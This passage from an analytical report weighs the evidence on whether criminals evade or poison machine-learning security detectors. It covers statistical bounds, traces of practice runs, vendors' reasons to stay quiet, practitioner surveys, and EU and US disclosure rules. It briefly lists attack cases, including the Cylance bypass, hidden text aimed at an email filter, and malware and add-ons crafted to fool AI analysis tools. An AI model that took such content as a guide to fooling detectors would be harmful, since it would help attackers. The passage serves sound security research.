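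The sample also covered just one month and the 40 domains that phishers imitated most, so it would have left out a careful attack on a small bank. Phishers reuse designs, so many of the 4,600 pages may have been copies of one another. If so, the sample contains far fewer independent observations, and the true limit is higher.

A vendor could draw a better sample from all the misses it eventually discovers, whether through another layer, a customer or a rescan, but the sample would still exclude the misses that nobody discovers. Even a small share of misses can also be a large number of attacks. In the invented example of 100,000 misses a month, a limit of 0.1% would allow up to 100 computed attacks.

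### What hidden attacks should leave behind

The idea that successful attacks go unnoticed is consistent with any number of reported cases, including none, so the lack of cases isn't evidence for it. It can be tested only if unnoticed attacks would leave traces outside vendors' reports.

Practice runs are one such trace. An attacker who queries a product to find a computed attack should produce a long series of nearly identical files, changed mostly in parts that don't affect how the program works. The series that researchers have found are short. The groups of similar files in the Anubis study contained 4.5 files on average, and the submitters whom Huang and colleagues identified had sent between eight and nine on average. In most of the 99 series in which detections fell, the drop took no more than three further versions, and in the longest it took 59. By comparison, the apparently automated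 entry in the phishing contest used 9,982 queries.

These numbers look like the work of people making a change, checking the result and trying again. They are evidence against automated searches on VirusTotal and Anubis during those years. The finding is limited because an attacker with a sophisticated tool would have good reason to avoid both services. If he worked on a proxy model and submitted only the finished file, he would leave no series of submissions.

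Widespread attacks should also leave traces, if Berlin was right that Sophos would quickly block them. But Sophos could block the files without working out that they were computed attacks, so even widespread use might not appear as such in the public record. Criminals would have little reason to keep using a tool that vendors kept blocking, though, so a small number of hidden attacks on valuable targets is more plausible than a large hidden trade.

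Examining criminals' own computers is the most direct test, because the findings don't depend on a vendor recognising an attack. In an extortion case that Unit 42 investigated, the attackers had installed older versions of Cortex XDR, a product of Unit 42's parent company, on machines they used for testing. They had also connected these machines to the victim's network, which accidentally gave investigators some access to them. The investigators recovered some of the attackers' files, including several copies of a program for disabling security software, videos of it working against various products, and tools for disguising code. The program was largely adapted from publicly available code. Unit 42 mentions no proxy model, optimiser or other sign of an attack on a learned detector.

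This fits what the leaked chats of Conti and Black Basta show, but three cases are too few to rule out much, and too few for the approximation 3/n. The exact formula gives a limit of 63%, so even if the three gangs were a random sample and investigators had seen everything they owned, well over half of all gangs could still be using computed attacks. The limit would fall to about 10% after 30 similar cases.

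Investigators could learn more from the database that police seized from AVCheck than from any single computer. They could search it for customers who submitted hundreds of versions of one file that differed only in a few inactive bytes. Finding such customers would be the first good evidence that criminals run automated searches against products. If there were none among the thousands of customers, any undetected attackers must have done all their testing in private.

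## Would vendors report such attacks if they saw them?

A vendor that recognises a missed file as an attack on its model must still decide whether to report it. The documented cases give some idea of what vendors choose to publish. Surveys can partly show what goes unreported, because people who answer in confidence have less reason to stay silent.

### Reasons to keep quiet

A vendor that admits criminals fooled its model gives competitors a sales argument. When Skylight published its bypass of Cylance's antivirus, Cylance had to dispute publicly how well it worked. A vendor that finds a similar weakness itself can retrain the model without disclosing the weakness and avoid a public dispute.

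Other criminals may also learn from what a vendor publishes. An ordinary software flaw is much less useful to them once customers install the fix, but a weakness in a model may remain after the repair. CERT/CC expected that the features Cylance kept in its model would allow many similar attacks.

A vendor may learn that its detector missed a file only because a customer suffered a break-in, and the customer may want to keep the break-in quiet for fear of lawsuits or regulators. Health-ISAC, a group through which health-care organisations share information about threats, reports in *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* that its chief security officer, Errol Weiss, said the US government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. He was talking about cyber incidents in general, but a break-in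 that began with a fooled detector would carry the same risks.

Even a willing vendor may have no obvious place to record the case. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, contrast this with ordinary software security, where a flaw gets a number in a public list called CVE and a severity score out of ten. They ask researchers to register weaknesses in models this way too, but say it is unclear how to score them. They also leave open what investigators should preserve after an attack, such as the model file, the training data or the queries. CERT/CC did publish a notice about Cylance, so it is possible to find a place, but Skylight had already made the weakness public.

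### Who published the known cases

Vendors also have reasons to publish. A discovery brings credit to their researchers, and a company that sells protection for AI systems benefits when customers believe criminals attack such systems. The table shows who disclosed ten of the known or suspected cases.

| Case | Who published it | Whose detector was at issue | What the publisher had to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
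| Doctored printer software, 2013 | Microsoft | Its own | A chance to explain an error that customers had seen, and to ask other vendors for help |
| Cerber's loader, 2017 | Trend Micro | Static models in general | Support for the layered protection it sells |
| False "not spam" reports, 2017–18 | Google | Its own | Credit for stopping or at least spotting the campaigns |
| Ransomware mutants, 2020 | McAfee, through MITRE | Several unnamed vendors' | Research credit |
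| Emotet's harmless code, 2020 | Deep Instinct | AI-based products in general | Attention for its own deep-learning antivirus |
| Altered phishing pages, 2022 | Researchers, two of them at Norton | Norton's | An academic paper |
| Skynet, 2025 | Check Point | AI analysis tools in general | Credit for the first known malware of its kind |
| Hidden French words, 2025 | Cisco Talos | Microsoft's email filter | Attention for a company that sells a competing filter |
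| False ESLint add-on, 2025 | Koi Security | AI code scanners, including its own | Proof that its scanner catches such text |
| Hidden stories in spam, 2026 | Barracuda | Email filters, including its own | Proof that its product catches such emails |

Publicity and research credit encourage vendors to report attacks. Check Point and Koi both publicised attempts that are not known to have succeeded against any product. But in seven of the ten cases, the publisher wrote about other companies' detectors, about detectors in general, or about an attack that its own product had caught.

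Microsoft, Google and the Norton researchers described attacks on their own companies' systems. But Norton's detector had referred the altered pages to analysts, and Google did not say whether the false reports let more spam through. Microsoft did admit a failure, but it was a false alarm that too many customers had seen for the company to hide, whereas customers would not notice a missed password stealer in the same way.

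No vendor in the table reports that a criminal targeted its own model, got a malicious file or message past it as a result, and harmed a customer. This could be because vendors hide such failures, because they rarely recognise them, or because such attacks are rare.

The false alarms of 2009 to 2013 are better evidence that vendors keep quiet about attacks. AVG's former chief technology officer remembered roughly 16 waves of bad samples, but Microsoft's papers describe only two, so most of the waves he remembered seem to have no comparable account. The affected companies discussed the problem privately in 2013, two years before Eugene Kaspersky's article about his company's false alarms. Antivirus companies can therefore share knowledge of an attack for years while the public hears little about it.

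This silence has limits. In the same history, Microsoft published within months, and former employees of other companies eventually talked to journalists. Rivals may also publish what a vendor would prefer to hide, as Talos did with Microsoft's language detector. An attack on a malware model is harder for a rival to expose, because the rival can see that another product missed a file but not the score the model gave it.

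### What practitioners say in confidence

The most useful survey is by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They used an anonymous online form to ask 32 questions of 139 people who work with machine learning, 15 of whom worked in IT security. They found participants through their own contacts and by messaging members of online communities, and paid nobody.

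Twenty-four people, or 17%, said they had experienced a circumvention of an AI-based system. Eight of them had seen more than four. The researchers asked all 24 to describe what happened:

| What the reply described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning of a model | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Another attack unrelated to machine learning, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
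| Too little to tell | 9 |

Participants did not mention a security product in any of the five cases, three of evasion and two of poisoning. One evasion case involved job seekers who spammed a system to improve their search results. The other two were errors by the image recognition in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the clearer poisoning case, workers labelling training data for a partner company stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation threatened their jobs. In the other, the participant said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs.

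Excluding the two vehicle errors, three of the 139 participants (2%) described an attack on machine learning. If the vehicle errors were attacks and all nine vague replies also referred to attacks on models, the number would rise to 14 (10%).

Two responses elsewhere in the questionnaire relate more closely to learned detectors. One participant had seen users try different comments to find out what triggered the company's spam and abuse models, then share what they learned. These users were testing ways to evade a learned detector in use, although they may not have been criminals. Another participant described something like poisoning, in which one very common malware family distorted a model's training data and made the new version worse than the last. The participant blamed a badly configured filter, but a vendor that saw only the worse model could easily have concluded that it had been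 attacked.

The survey suggests that companies leave a modest number of incidents unreported. Grosse and colleagues present their results as the first estimate of real incidents that the media had not covered, and the sabotaged labels are the kind of incident a company would have little reason to announce. But even though the respondents were anonymous, none of them clearly described criminals attacking a security product.

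Fifteen security workers are too few to exclude much. Suppose none of them had seen such an attack, and that they were a random sample of people in the field. The share of security workers who had seen one could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%,

with 95% confidence. The sample was not random either, and many people in IT security never work on a detector. Anonymity also did not persuade everyone. Of ten people who explained why they would not take part, nine thought they knew too little or that the topic did not concern them, and one cited confidentiality.

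Siva Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, drew a larger share of their sample from the security industry, with ten of their 28 organisations in cybersecurity. At each organisation, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who in some smaller organisations were the same person. They asked about fears and preparations, and give no count of real attacks. Microsoft also sells security products, so some of the ten security organisations may have been speaking to a competitor.

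Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and only two chose adversarial examples, the category that includes evasion. The choices add up to 29, although each organisation could make only one. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The interviews are better evidence of whether organisations could recognise an attack than of whether they would report one. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The paper's introduction puts the number that lacked the right tools to protect their models at 25 of 28, but its findings put it at 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer satisfactorily. By either count, most of these organisations would have had trouble noticing an attack, whether or not they would have reported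 it.

In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) found the same problem among people who build models. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited on Upwork, a website for freelancers. They did not mention security when recruiting, to avoid over-representing people interested in it. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and none reported monitoring a model for them.

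None of the 21 is listed as working on a security product, though one did not disclose what their models were for. The closest thing to a report of real attacks came from a defence contractor working for an intelligence agency, who said of them, "we see it all the time". The contractor's remark doesn't identify an attacker or an incident, and it is unclear how the contractor would know without monitoring. If the remark is accurate, it suggests that governments keep some knowledge of real attacks secret, though the attackers in those cases are more likely to be foreign states than criminals.

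The most recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), also used interviews with industry professionals and was modeled on the work of Siva Kumar and colleagues. Its four interview hypotheses concern the participants' backgrounds, how they educate themselves, their companies' policies, and the effect of time, ethics and money on security, and none concerns how often attacks occur.

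### Does any law require disclosure?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the most likely source of a legal duty to report such attacks. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act covers software and hardware that connects to other devices or networks, including antivirus software. It also covers a model on the vendor's own servers if the product needs that model to perform one of its functions.

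According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on a severe incident within a month.

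Whether an evaded detector counts depends on how the Act defines "vulnerability". The definition covers any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a model's blind spot. A passage in the preamble names data poisoning and adversarial attacks as vulnerabilities specific to AI, but it is about assessing the risks of products that EU law classifies as high-risk AI systems and does not mention reporting.

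The preamble explains active exploitation more narrowly, as a security breach that resulted from a malicious actor's use of a flaw in the product. Its examples are weaknesses in identification and authentication. When a detector misses a password stealer, the password stealer causes the breach, and a vendor could argue that the detector merely failed to prevent it.

A very broad reading would also have the absurd result that vendors could hardly sell a learned detector. From December 2027, the Act will require manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to their own assessment of the risks. Every antivirus vendor knows that some altered malware will get past its models, and this reading would count each such miss as an exploitable vulnerability.

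The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* say that manufacturers must judge case by case whether someone could exploit a weakness under practical conditions. The definitions do not settle where the boundary lies, but one sensible reading might be that the weakness must be specific and repeatable. The Cylance bypass would then qualify if criminals used it, because the same addition worked on malicious files in general, while one repackaged file that happened to score below the threshold would not.

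Poisoning fits better under the other reporting duty, which covers severe incidents. The preamble describes a severe incident as one that affects a manufacturer's development, production or maintenance in a way that could increase the risk to users. An attacker who corrupts an antivirus model's training data would seem to cause such an incident.

Even on a generous reading, the Act applies only to what a vendor knows. The Commission's FAQs say that manufacturers don't have to look for exploitation. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission's non-binding guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. A vendor that retrains its model without investigating why the model missed a file may never reach that degree of certainty.

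The public may not see the reports either. They go to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a confidential platform. ENISA must prepare a report on trends every two years, but the Act only requires it to submit this to the Cooperation Group, an official EU body. ENISA will also add fixed vulnerabilities to a public database if the manufacturer agrees. The system is still new, and ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page lists an upgrade on 4 November 2026, less than two months after reporting began.

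US rules are even less likely to reveal a fooled model, because they apply mainly to the organisation that suffers an incident. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to the government within 72 hours. A hospital whose antivirus missed a ransomware file might have to report the ransomware, but it would not know how the model had scored the file. The vendor would probably have nothing to report, because nobody had broken into its own computers. A listed vendor might have to disclose a poisoning attack on its own systems if the attack did enough damage to matter to investors.

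### Sharing incidents in confidence

Confidential sharing could overcome some of these obstacles without a legal duty to report. MITRE (2024) launched a scheme for sharing information about AI incidents in October 2024, with partners including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised data about other incidents. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes this as an exchange in which companies reveal their own incidents to learn about others'.

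*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) says that an incident report can cover the affected model or data, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. MITRE records this in a format that security companies already use to exchange data about threats. The scheme therefore provides a natural place to record that a model was fooled, which Siva Kumar and colleagues had found missing.

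The reporting scheme protects vendors less well from commercial embarrassment. CrowdStrike and Microsoft, which sell competing EDR products, are both partners. A vendor with an unusual detector might worry that a rival would recognise the detector from an anonymised report. Antivirus companies also already exchange malware samples, so they may have less to gain from membership than a bank or hospital.

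The scheme has produced few public results. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists more than 20 new case studies and a first Rapid Response Report, a format for analysing new incidents quickly, among the results of the wider project. It does not say how many incidents companies have submitted in confidence. Since the launch, MITRE's public catalogue has gained two Incidents about malware or phishing detection: the Norton pages and Skynet. Both had already appeared in published research, so neither is evidence of unpublished cases.

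The US government has planned a similar body. According to Cybersecurity Dive, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a centre where companies and agencies could share information about threats to AI security. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that the centre was still in development in February 2026.

### How much could silence hide?

Vendors can hide only the attacks they recognise. In the earlier invented example, they recognised five of a thousand computed attacks, so even if they published nothing, they would be hiding only those five. To have a large secret collection, vendors would have to be much better at recognising these attacks than the interviews suggest.

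It would also require many people to keep quiet. Let k be the number of people who know about at least one hidden case, and ℓ the chance that any one of them reveals it over some period. If they act independently, the chance that nothing gets out is

(1 − ℓ)ᵏ.

Suppose that 20 people know about each case, that no one knows about more than one, and that ℓ is 1%. The probability that every case stays secret would then be about 37% for five cases and about one in 23,000 for 50. The assumptions are invented, and the second probability is too low if the same few analysts handle all the cases. But the example shows why it is much more plausible that vendors are hiding a few cases than many, especially in an industry whose former employees have talked to reporters about supposed sabotage.

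Vendors also have no control over some of the evidence. The exchanges quoted from the leaked chats of the Conti and Black Basta gangs show them buying and testing security products instead of attacking machine-learning models, and vendors' reluctance to report embarrassing attacks cannot explain this.

The evidence suggests that vendors describe attacks they stopped but leave out scores, success rates and harm to their own customers. There is little evidence that they are concealing many criminal attacks on their models. If there are hidden cases, they are probably a few attacks on valuable targets, each known to one vendor and a small team of investigators. The attackers would have kept their tools out of other companies' sample collections, and no arrest or leak would have exposed them. Governments may also know of some cases, as the defence contractor's remark suggests, but those would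 be weak evidence about ordinary crime.
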